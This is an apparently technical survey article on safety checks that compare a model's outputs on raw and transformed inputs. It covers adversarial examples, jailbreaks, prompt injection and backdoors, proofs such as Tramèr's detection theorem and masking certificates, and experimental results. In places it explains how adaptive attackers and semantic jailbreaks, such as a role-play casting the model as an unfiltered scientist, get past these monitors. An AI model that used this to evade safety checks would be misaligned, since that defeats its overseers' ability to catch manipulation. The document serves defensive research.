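# Disagreement between raw and transformed versions of an input as a safety signal

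## What it means to compare two versions of one input

A machine-learning model computes its output from exact pixels or characters, but its users care about what those pixels or characters show or mean. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after slight blurring, and a customer who rewords a refund request is still asking for a refund. Some safety systems rely on this by running a model on both the original input and an altered version, and treating a large change in the output as a warning that someone has tampered with the input. Researchers developed these checks for image classifiers and have since tried them on speech recognizers, chat models and AI agents, which read material and take actions for a user.

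Each version of an input is a *view*. The raw view is the input as it arrived. Every other view comes from a *transformation*, an operation that should keep what matters in the input while changing its form.

The checks target several kinds of attack. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a chat model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email, so that the system obeys the attacker instead of its user. The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes this weakness to how applications combine untrusted text with a prompt from a more trusted party. A *backdoor* is behavior that an attacker hides in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger,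 such as a small white square in an image. Many developers also run a *guard model*, a separate model that judges whether a prompt or a response is safe. Attackers can fool guard models too, so a check may compare a guard model's verdicts on two versions of an input, as well as a chat model's answers.

### The basic calculation

Write $x$ for the raw input, $T$ for the transformation, $f$ for the model, $d$ for a distance between two outputs and $\tau$ for a threshold. The alarm goes off when

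$$d(f(x), f(T(x))) > \tau.$$

The quantity on the left is the *disagreement score*. The first well-known example, *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), used the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities that a classifier gives each class on the two views.

In an invented example, a filter gives a message a probability of 0.95 of being harmless and 0.05 of being harmful, but gives a paraphrase of it 0.30 and 0.70. The score is |0.95 − 0.30| + |0.05 − 0.70| = 1.30. Scores range from 0, for identical outputs, to 2, for complete confidence in different classes. With a threshold of 1, this message would raise the alarm, while one that moves from 0.90/0.10 to 0.84/0.16 would score 0.12 and pass.

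The score doesn't show which version the model got right. A harmless message with unlucky phrasing might get 0.30/0.70 in its raw form and 0.95/0.05 after paraphrase, which also gives a score of 1.30. A defender who wants to treat the two cases differently has to record the direction of the change separately.

When Xu and colleagues used several transformations, they took the largest of the scores, reasoning that different transformations expose different attacks. They noted that this rule can produce more false alarms, because the largest score on a legitimate input comes from whichever transformation damages it most.

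Chat models return text instead of a short list of probabilities, so computing the distance takes more steps. *JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes a set of altered prompts and collects the model's response to each. It turns every response into a vector and computes how similar each response is to the others. It then rescales each response's similarities to sum to 1, so that they can be treated as a probability distribution, and compares these distributions in pairs using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the divergence for any pair exceeds a threshold (0.02 for text prompts to GPT-3.5), the system flags the original prompt. The comparison uses only the responses to the altered prompts and leaves out the response to the original.

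### How to score a check

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that raise the alarm, and the detection rate is the share of attacks that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The *AUROC* summarizes this trade-off as the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A check can have a good AUROC even if almost all of its alarms are false, because attacks are usually rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, and a check catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 inputs, it catches 9 of the 10 attacks but also flags about 500 harmless inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real attacks.

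The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. It also affects detection rates, since researchers have to decide whether failed attempts count as attacks. In their survey of image detectors, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) count only adversarial examples that fooled the model, and Zhang and colleagues likewise tested only on prompts that had worked. The choice matters particularly for a disagreement check, because when an attack fails on the raw view, the model is probably right on both views and there is no disagreement to detect.

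All these numbers depend on what the attacker knows. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish attackers who are unaware of the detector, those who know its type, and those who know its full configuration. An *adaptive attacker* knows the check and designs inputs to pass it, which here means finding an input that fools the model on both views at once. One general method for this is expectation over transformation, which NIST defines as optimizing an input against a distribution of transformations instead of one fixed view. Its original purpose was to make adversarial examples keep working when the angle and viewpoint change in the physical world.

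### The premise, and how it fails

Every check of this kind assumes that attacks are more fragile than benign inputs. Zhang and colleagues build on this assumption, arguing that a small edit can undo an attack because attackers find their inputs through long searches or build them on crafted templates. The strongest example is GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to find a near-gibberish string and appends it to a harmful request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites published results in which GCG's success rate falls below 1% once a defender randomly changes 10% of the characters. People and capable models can usually still read an ordinary question with that many typos.

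But an attack can survive the transformation. Pratap and colleagues call a jailbreak *semantic* if it reads as fluent language and contains no short stretch of text whose removal would disarm it. In one of their examples, the prompt casts the model as a fictional scientist without safety filters and asks it to narrate a scene in which a villain does something dangerous. The attack consists of the request and its framing, so a paraphrase that keeps the meaning also keeps the attack, and a better paraphraser preserves it more faithfully. The model then answers both versions in the same harmful way, and the disagreement score stays near zero.

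The comparison can also fail because the transformation changes a model's verdict on an honest input. Models respond to features that users regard as irrelevant, such as language and tone, and a transformation can change these too. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), translating a request changed up to 12.1% of a guard model's verdicts. Tone can have a larger effect. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) covers 647 requests, each in three wordings from soft to blunt with the same intent. The guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the soft versions and 94% of the blunt ones. A paraphraser that makes text blunter would therefore create many disagreements on requests that contain no trick, and one that softens text could remove evidence of harm from the transformed version.

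### Families of transformation

| Family | What the defender does | What should remain | What should break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and blurring | Changes random characters, smooths pixels | What a person would still recognize | Exact pixel or character patterns |
| Masking | Hides or deletes words, image patches or the end of a prompt | Enough content to answer from | A short string or patch that carries the attack |
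| Word substitution | Swaps words for synonyms | Sentence structure and general sense | Dependence on particular words |
| Paraphrase | Has a model reword the whole text | Meaning | Templates and nonsense strings |
| Back-translation | Translates into another language and back | Meaning and instructions | Original phrasing and word order |
| Normalization | Replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters | The text as a person reads it | Disguises at the level of characters |
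| Decoding | Turns a cipher or encoding into plain text | The hidden message | The cover that hid it from a filter |
| Change of context | Removes a hint, a surrounding story or an assigned task | The part of the input under test | The influence of the surroundings |

Whether a transformation disrupts an attack depends on how well the two match. Xu and colleagues explain this with images whose pixels have brightness values from 0 to 1. Rounding every pixel to pure black or white, with the cutoff at 0.5, cancels a change of up to 0.30 in any pixel that started below 0.20 or at 0.80 or above. It does nothing against an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. Median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, removes such isolated specks. Aldahdooh and colleagues warn that a badly chosen transformation may enlarge the disturbance that the attacker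 introduced.

With text it is harder to tell whether a transformation has preserved the meaning. Zhang and colleagues show this with a long role-play jailbreak. Synonym replacement turned "hypothetical story" into "supposititious fib". Back-translation rewrote an order never to say that something can't be done, and dropped the negative in "can't". That weakens the jailbreak, which is what the defender wants. But dropping the negative from an honest question about which two medicines a patient can't combine would reverse its meaning, and the model would be right to answer the two versions differently.

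### Four uses of a second view

Papers on these defenses often group together methods that use the transformed input differently. *SALLIE* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks and injections, makes one useful distinction. Some defenses preprocess a prompt, for example by paraphrasing it, to disrupt an attack. Others test whether the model behaves consistently across several altered versions of the prompt, which requires repeated model calls.

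A defender can use disagreement between the two outputs as an *alarm*, or can discard the raw input and *answer only the transformed version*. Success with this second method, repair, is indirect evidence for an alarm, because if an attack fools the model on the raw input and the model handles the paraphrase correctly, the two outputs must differ. But an alarm can also work when repair fails. A classifier may give a new wrong answer on a blurred image, and that difference still triggers the alarm. Xu and colleagues thought their color-reduced images were not classified well enough to serve as a defense alone, but used them for detection. Studies of repair also tend not to measure an alarm's false positive rate, since they measure how good the answers to harmless prompts remain and not how often the two answers differ.

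*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that falls between detecting an attack and repairing the prompt. The chat model answers the prompt, a second model guesses from the answer what the request was, and the chat model then receives the guessed request. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too; otherwise the user gets the first answer unchanged. Disagreement therefore counts only when the chat model answers the original prompt but refuses the guessed one. The guess is based on the model's output, which an attacker controls less directly than the prompt. A wrong guess could make the system refuse a harmless user, so when the necessary probabilities are available, the system skips the test if the original answer is too improbable given the guessed request.

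*Voting* combines the results from many altered copies of an input into one. Pratap and colleagues describe three variants that return a majority decision. SmoothLLM changes random characters in each copy, Semantic Smoothing paraphrases, summarizes or similarly rewrites the copies, and Self-Denoised Smoothing masks words and has the model fill the gaps. If seven copies out of ten lead to a refusal and three to a harmful answer, the majority decision is a refusal, and the split, which an alarm would have used, is discarded. Erase-and-Check is stricter. It deletes tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes) and treats the prompt as harmful if a safety filter flags any of the shortened versions. Results for all these methods show how often attacks fail on altered copies, but not how much an honest prompt's copies would disagree with one another.

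A developer can also train the model to be consistent across the two versions. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind paired clean prompts with wrapped ones, which contained the same request plus a jailbreak text or a user's mistaken opinion. One method trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the response it gave to the clean one, and the other trains its internal activations on the wrapped prompt to match those on the clean one. To test whether matching activations could work, they first copied the clean prompt's activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the wrapped prompt. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying.

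The experiment supports the idea that the difference between a model's responses to two versions of a prompt contains information about manipulation. But a deployed system could not make the same comparison, because it has only the wrapped prompt, whereas the researchers began with the clean one. Irpan and colleagues call it impractical to unwrap arbitrary harmful prompts. Training may also weaken the signal, because a model that has learned to answer both versions alike will show little difference between them, even when both answers are wrong. A follow-up, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), compares four such training methods on five models. It measures susceptibility to a user's opinion by comparing answers to many questions with and without the hint, to see how much more often the model gives the suggested answer when the hint is present.

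### When agreement is the warning

Some transformations should change the output, so the check instead raises the alarm when the output changes too little, i.e. when $d(f(x), f(T(x))) < \tau$. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used this to detect backdoors in image classifiers. In its worked example, a backdoor planted with 600 doctored training images made the classifier read any handwritten digit as a 7 if the image had a small square in the corner. When other digits were laid over an incoming 8, the predictions varied with the digit on top, unless the 8 had the square, in which case the prediction was always 7. The check computes the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over the classes, and raises the alarm when it is low.

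Defenses against backdoor triggers in text classifiers have used both a changed prediction and an unchanged one as the warning sign. *RAP* (2021) adds a rare word, tuned so that on clean text it lowers the classifier's confidence in a chosen class by at least a set amount, such as 0.1. If the confidence barely moves, the system treats the input as carrying a trigger, because something stronger than the ordinary content is holding the prediction in place. *ParaFuzz* (2023) has ChatGPT paraphrase the text to try to remove the trigger, and treats a changed prediction as suspicious because clean text should keep its label. In general, a change is suspicious when the transformation removes the attack but keeps the content, while a lack of change is suspicious when the transformation suppresses the content but leaves the attack. Some checks on AI agents rely on the second case. They run the agent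 again with the user's task masked and look for actions it still takes.

The detector of Zhang and colleagues flags a prompt if the model's responses to altered copies of it differ too much, or if the model refuses every copy. The second rule is needed because the alterations sometimes disable a jailbreak in every copy. The model then refuses them all, and the responses agree so closely that the disagreement score alone would miss the attack. However, this rule also flags any harmless prompt that an overcautious model refuses in every version.

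## What has been proved about disagreement checks

A proof covers every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet and attacks by someone who knows the check in full, whereas a detection experiment covers only the attacks it tests. A proof that no such attack can succeed unnoticed on a given input is a *certificate* for that input. The broadest theorem about detectors is discouraging because it shows that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. The encouraging results concern narrower attacks, such as a patch on an image or a short string added to a prompt.

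### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that letting a model decline to answer when it detects a manipulated image helps less than it seems to. Detection looks easier than classification because a model might notice that something is wrong with an image even when it can't classify it correctly.

Let $x$ be an image with correct label $y$, and let $d$ now measure the distance between two inputs instead of two outputs. A classifier always returns a class, but a detector may also return $\bot$ to reject the input. A disagreement check is a detector because it returns the model's answer when the views agree and $\bot$ when the alarm goes off.

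A classifier's *robust risk* at distance $\varepsilon$ is the share of images for which an attacker can find a misclassified version within that distance:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x}) \ne y\}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. For a detector, rejecting a manipulated image counts as a success and rejecting a clean one counts as a failure:

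$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \ne y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right].$$

Without the condition on the clean image, a detector could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

Suppose a detector has robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon$. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier $g$, which first runs the detector on a possibly manipulated image $\hat{x}$. If the detector outputs a class, $g$ returns that class. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, $g$ searches all the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class the detector assigns to that image. If there is none, $g$ returns a random class. Tramèr proves that the robust risk of $g$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $\beta$.

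For the proof, suppose that an attacker fools $g$ with an image $\hat{x}$ that lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the clean image $x$. This can happen in three ways:

1. The detector accepted $\hat{x}$ and named the wrong class.
2. The detector rejected $\hat{x}$, but the search found an accepted image $x'$ with the wrong class. By the triangle inequality, $d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$. So $x'$ is an attack within distance $\varepsilon$ that the detector misses.
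3. The search found nothing. The detector therefore rejects everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and that includes the clean image $x$.

In each case the detector also fails on $x$, so $g$ fails only on images where the detector does.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector classifies $\hat{x}$, searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that gets a different class, and rejects $\hat{x}$ if one exists. This is a disagreement check with an exhaustive search in place of the transformation. Suppose that an attack $\hat{x}$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ passed with the wrong class. Then every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ would get that wrong class. But the image halfway between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, where the robust classifier gives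 the right class. The detector also rejects clean images if the classifier's output changes nearby, so its accuracy on clean images is only the classifier's robust accuracy.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many. Detection requires valid messages to be far enough apart that this number of errors can't turn one into another, so a message with half as many errors is still closer to the original than to any other valid message. Clean images correspond to valid messages, and searching for a nearby accepted image corresponds to decoding.

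### Using the theorem as a plausibility test

The searches make both constructions too slow for practical use, but they let Tramèr translate claims about detectors, which are hard to judge, into claims about classifiers, which have a long record of results. His example uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images in ten classes, and an attacker who may change every pixel by a limited amount, where 8/255 means eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, then there is a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255, so claiming such a detector amounts to claiming a large advance in robust classification.

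Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers better than the best known. One detector's claimed robust accuracy was at least 75%, while the best classifier reached only 30% against changes half as large. Another detector was said to resist changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned one into the other. Some gaps were smaller. One detector's claim of at least 7% compares with 5% for the best classifier, and feature squeezing's implied 67% compares with 54%. Tramèr thinks the main cause is that most of the papers tested fixed attacks instead of attacks designed against the detector.

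Tramèr concedes that a very slow classifier might really be that good, but he knows of no method that turns extra computation into robustness, and the evidence suggests that the limit is training data. For example, standard robust training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and falls short only on new ones. Certified results also fit the theorem closely. A certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

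The best classifiers have improved since then but haven't closed the gap. At 8/255, the usual test distance, accuracy on CIFAR-10 remains in the low 70s. *Adversarial Robustness*, a page on the benchmark tracker CodeSOTA, lists 66.1% for a 2021 model and 71.1% for a 2023 model. A newer and larger network from Bartoldson and colleagues held first place on the main leaderboard, RobustBench, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The field also seems to have slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 RobustBench models for this setting, none from after 2024. A claim of 90% for a detector at 16/255 would therefore still imply a major advance in classification.

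### Whether the theorem reaches prompts

The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and some distances between texts do. If a detector resists every change of up to ten characters, a slow classifier exists that resists every change of up to five. But attackers of chat models rarely work under such a limit. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that someone trying to get around a model's safety training has no reason to hide the changes, and that the added text can be longer than the request. A position paper on attacks against language models, *Position* (2025), notes that researchers now often study attackers with no limit. Without a limit, no detector can meet Tramèr's definition, because the attacker may change a harmful request into any other text, including harmless questions that the detector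 has to accept.

Difference in meaning would be a more natural measure of distance between prompts. Adding "not" to an instruction is a tiny edit that reverses it, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) defines a jailbreak as a rewritten malicious input that keeps the original's intent and that the model answers. Measured by intent, the distance between the two inputs is zero. The theorem would apply to a measure of meaning that obeyed the triangle inequality, but nobody can compute one reliably. The same paper notes that a judge that could detect jailbreaks perfectly would already have solved the jailbreak problem.

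A jailbreak starts from a request that the model should refuse, whereas an attack on an image classifier starts from an ordinary picture. Kumar and colleagues observe that hardly anyone would disguise a safe prompt as a harmful one, so a guard model only has to catch harmful prompts disguised as safe ones. If the guard model has a reject option, its operator can turn it into an ordinary classifier by counting every rejection as "harmful". This conversion requires no search and keeps the full distance $\varepsilon$ instead of half. So for guard models, detecting an attack is no easier than classifying the prompt. A paper that reports a nearly perfect disagreement alarm for jailbreaks is also reporting a nearly perfect guard model, which readers can compare with the best existing guards.

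### A proof for image patches

In a patch attack, the attacker can change pixels in any way, but only inside one small region, as with a sticker on a road sign. The defender assumes a maximum patch size but doesn't know where the patch is. Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover this case because the usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels changed, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Two images can each be one patch away from a third and still differ from each other in two separate places, which no single patch could produce.

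Against patch attacks, a disagreement check has a short and complete proof. The defender prepares a set of masks such that every possible patch lies entirely under at least one of them. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) shows that the masks can be spaced $s$ pixels apart and still cover every patch of width $p$ if each mask is $p + s - 1$ pixels wide.

Write $x \odot M$ for the image $x$ under mask $M$, and suppose that the model classifies the clean image correctly under every mask, so that $f(x \odot M) = y$ for all $M$. An attacker adds a patch and gets an image $x'$ with $f(x') \ne y$. Some mask $M^*$ covers the whole patch. Since $x$ and $x'$ differ only under the patch, they look identical under this mask: $x' \odot M^* = x \odot M^*$. Therefore

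$$f(x' \odot M^*) = f(x \odot M^*) = y \ne f(x').$$

The raw view and one masked view disagree, which triggers the alarm. The argument doesn't depend on what the patch contains, so it holds however clever the attacker is and however much they know about the check.

A clean image that the model classifies correctly gets the certificate if no mask changes the prediction. If a mask does change it, the same rule raises a false alarm. So in this simple version, the false positive rate among correctly classified clean images is exactly the share without a certificate.

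*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) loosens this link by ignoring masked predictions whose confidence falls below a threshold. This avoids some false alarms, but an image is now certified only if every masked prediction is both correct and confident. On a certified image, the system will either answer correctly or raise the alarm, whatever the patch. *PatchGuard++* also applies the masks to the network's internal features instead of the image's pixels, so the slowest part of the computation runs only once per image. To limit how many features a patch can affect, it uses a network in which each feature depends on an area of only 33 × 33 pixels. The table gives the paper's results for square patches that cover 2% of the image (2.4% for CIFAR-10). ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and ImageNette is an easier selection of ten of them.

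| Dataset | Clean accuracy, threshold 0.8 | Certified, threshold 0.8 | Clean accuracy, threshold 0.5 | Certified, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 96.9% | 87.7% | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.9% | 28.0% | 60.9% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.8% | 68.9% | 78.0% | 76.3% |

Lowering the threshold makes more masked predictions count, which adds both certificates and false alarms. On CIFAR-10, it raises the share of images certified by 7.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 6.8 points. Much of the weakness on ImageNet comes from the restricted network, which classifies less accurately than an ordinary one even without masks.

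PatchCleanser also recovers the correct label. It first applies each mask on its own, and if all the predictions agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, for each minority prediction, it keeps the mask that produced it and adds every possible second mask, one at a time. If the label stays the same with every second mask, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority prediction passes this test, it returns the majority label.

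PatchCleanser's guarantee holds if the model classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. One of the first masks hides the patch and gives the right label, so a unanimous first round must be right. The second round rejects any wrong minority label, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the majority label is wrong, the mask that hides the patch is in the minority and its label passes the second round, so the system returns that label instead of the majority label. With an ordinary modern classifier, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels.

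To detect two patches at once, the simple alarm would need correct predictions under every pair of masks, which is also the condition for correcting one patch. Error-correcting codes have the same relation between detection and correction, and it holds here even though Tramèr's distance argument doesn't apply.

### Masking certificates in late 2026

These certificates start from a clean image with a known label. A test set can therefore show how often a system would withstand a patch, but in deployment nobody knows whether an incoming image is already patched. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking methods for recovering the label can never certify a patched image that has fooled the model, if the clean version was certifiable. As in the alarm argument, one mask hides the patch and restores the original label, so the predictions lack the unanimity that a certificate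 needs.

MRCert uses up to four masks at a time and sets different conditions for inputs that look clean and inputs that look patched. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images, each 224 pixels wide, with patches 16 pixels wide. MRCert returned the correct label with a valid certificate for 35.1% of the patched images that fooled the underlying model. PatchCURE, the leading earlier masking method, certified none. With 32-pixel patches, which cover 2% of the image, MRCert's figure fell to 24.8%. Because of its extra conditions, MRCert certified fewer clean images than PatchCURE, with 57.8% versus 63.5% against the smaller patch and 39.5% versus 53.4% against the larger one.

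Certificates that guarantee only detection cover more images. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) extends them to images whose masked predictions don't all agree and reports 82.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet against one square patch covering 1% of the image.

Performance also depends on the kind of image. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of German road sign test images with one normally trained network and 4.8% with another. A road sign's class depends on a small symbol in the middle, so speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits. The smaller network had an error rate of about 3% with a mask near the border and 50% to 59% with a mask over the center. With that network,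 PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit images. A central mask would also set off a simple disagreement alarm on many clean signs, because it would change the prediction.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by pairs of the defense's masks, with extra weight on the center. The certified share rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defense in place fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The certified share rose because more images met the condition of the same proof after training.

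### SmoothLLM's guarantee for prompts

Two defenses for chat models, SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, come with theorems of their own. In SmoothLLM, a separate judge marks the responses to $N$ randomly altered copies of the prompt as harmful or not, and the majority decides which kind of response the user gets. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, calculate how often this protects the model. If each copy has an independent chance $\alpha$ of breaking the attack, then

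$$\Pr[\text{defended}] = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

This is the chance that at least half of the copies break the attack. With $N = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, it is about 0.95. About 0.10 of that comes from five-five ties, which count in the defender's favor. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the chance is about 0.00006.

A disagreement alarm could instead compare the raw prompt, on which the attack works, with all of the same ten copies, and go off if even one copy breaks the attack. The chance of an alarm is then $1 - (1-\alpha)^{10}$.

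| Chance that a copy breaks the attack | Majority vote defends | At least one copy disagrees with the raw prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.953 | above 0.999 |
| 0.50 | 0.623 | 0.999 |
| 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.972 |
| 0.05 | 0.00006 | 0.401 |

The alarm is much more sensitive than the vote, including to chance refusals of harmless prompts. If random typos make the model refuse a harmless prompt 1% of the time, ten copies will set off the alarm on almost 10% of such prompts. The theorem doesn't limit this rate, because it covers only prompts that contain an attack.

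The value of $\alpha$ depends on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues consider a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix, and call the suffix *k-unstable* if the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change. They then calculate $\alpha$ from $k$, the lengths of the prompt and the suffix, and the share of characters changed, by counting the possible changes. The prompts they used against Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the characters means 16 changes, about nine of them in the suffix on average. If five changes in the suffix are enough to break the attack, it fails on almost every copy.

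The guarantee therefore holds only if the attack is fragile, which nobody can check in advance for an unseen prompt. Robey and colleagues support the fragility assumption with measurements on suffixes from GCG, the gradient-based attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by allowing a small, bounded share of the heavily altered copies to succeed. This fits real suffixes better but requires an estimate of that share for the attack in question. The formula also assumes an error-free judge. Robey and colleagues found that after heavy alteration of the prompt, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and that several common judges mark such replies as successful jailbreaks.

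### Erase-and-Check's guarantee

Erase-and-Check's theorem doesn't require the attack to be fragile. In the suffix version, the system deletes up to $D$ tokens one by one from the end of the prompt, and labels the prompt harmful if its safety filter flags the full prompt or any shortened one. When the filter passes the full prompt but flags a shortened one, the system acts as a disagreement alarm that reacts to changes only in that direction.

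Suppose that an attacker takes a harmful prompt $P$ and appends a suffix $S$ of at most $D$ tokens. One of the shortened versions has lost exactly the suffix and so equals $P$. If the filter flags $P$, then Erase-and-Check must flag $P + S$. Averaged over a set of harmful prompts, this gives the theorem of Kumar and colleagues:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{Erase-and-Check}(P+S)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for every } S \text{ with } |S| \le D,$$

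where 1 means "harmful" and 0 means "safe". The detection rate on attacked prompts is at least the filter's rate on the same prompts without an attack, so measuring it doesn't require running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified detection of 92% of 520 harmful prompts. With DistilBERT, a small classifier that they had trained for the purpose, they certified all of 120. Its training prompts came from the same collection as its test prompts, however, and a different style of request could give a lower figure.

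The theorem holds only if the added text fits within the number of tokens that the system deletes and the filter recognizes the harmful request once the addition is gone. Kumar and colleagues extended the proof to a block of text inserted anywhere in the prompt and to single tokens scattered through it, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. A prompt of 30 tokens has 768,212 versions with up to six tokens missing. Checking for six scattered tokens took about 28 seconds per prompt with DistilBERT, compared with 0.3 seconds for two.

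The proof does not limit how often harmless prompts are flagged, and each additional version gives the filter another chance to flag one by mistake. For example, deleting the end of "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" can leave "How do I kill a child", which any filter should flag. Kumar and colleagues measured this risk on safe prompts written by ChatGPT. When the system checked versions with up to 20 tokens deleted from the end, it passed 97% of the safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the system had to allow for insertions anywhere in the prompt. Training DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts probably helped it avoid the same decline.

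Semantic jailbreaks meet neither defense's conditions, and Pratap and colleagues designed their 2026 audit to test what happens then.

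## Experiments on image, speech and text classifiers

Certificates cover patches on images and short additions to prompts. For most other attacks, the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers collect attacks that succeed against an undefended model, run the check on them and on harmless inputs, and count the alarms. The attacks are fixed and were not designed to get past the check.

These experiments, most of them from 2017 to 2023, used small image classifiers, early neural speech recognizers and sentiment classifiers that newer models have replaced. Their detection rates are therefore a poor guide to how a check would perform on a current system, but they still help explain why a check separates some attacks from harmless inputs and misses others.

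### Images

In their feature squeezing experiments, Xu and colleagues used three kinds of transformation: reducing the number of color levels, median smoothing, and non-local smoothing, which averages a patch of the image with similar patches from elsewhere in it. They used the largest of the resulting L1 distances as the disagreement score.

They tested the check on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. From each dataset they took 100 images that the classifier got right and ran nine to eleven attacks on each image. They added an equal number of ordinary test images, then used half of the combined set to choose the threshold and the other half to measure performance.

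Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only the harmless images, choosing a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded, so a defender can do this without having seen any attacks. The thresholds also show how much the transformations disturb normal inputs. On MNIST the threshold was 0.0029, so squeezing hardly changed the prediction for an ordinary digit. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.14 and on ImageNet 1.21. Half of an L1 score is the amount of probability that has moved between classes, so on CIFAR-10 an input is flagged only when more than 57% of the probability moves.

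The table gives the share of successful attacks that the best combination of transformations caught. FGSM changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, in a single step that increases the classifier's error, and BIM repeats this in smaller steps. DeepFool looks for the nearest boundary between classes. JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels. The Carlini-Wagner attacks search at length for the smallest change that works, and the three versions measure the size of that change differently. Where the table gives a range, the attack targeted two different wrong classes.

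| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | no result | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| JSMA | 100% | 83.7–88.5% | no result |
| Carlini-Wagner, smallest maximum change to any pixel | 100% | 98.1–100% | 97.9–100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, smallest overall change | 100% | 100% | 91.5–100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, fewest pixels changed | 91.1–93.8% | 98.1–100% | 98.2–100% |
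| All successful attacks | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| False positive rate | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| AUROC | 0.994 | 0.957 | 0.942 |

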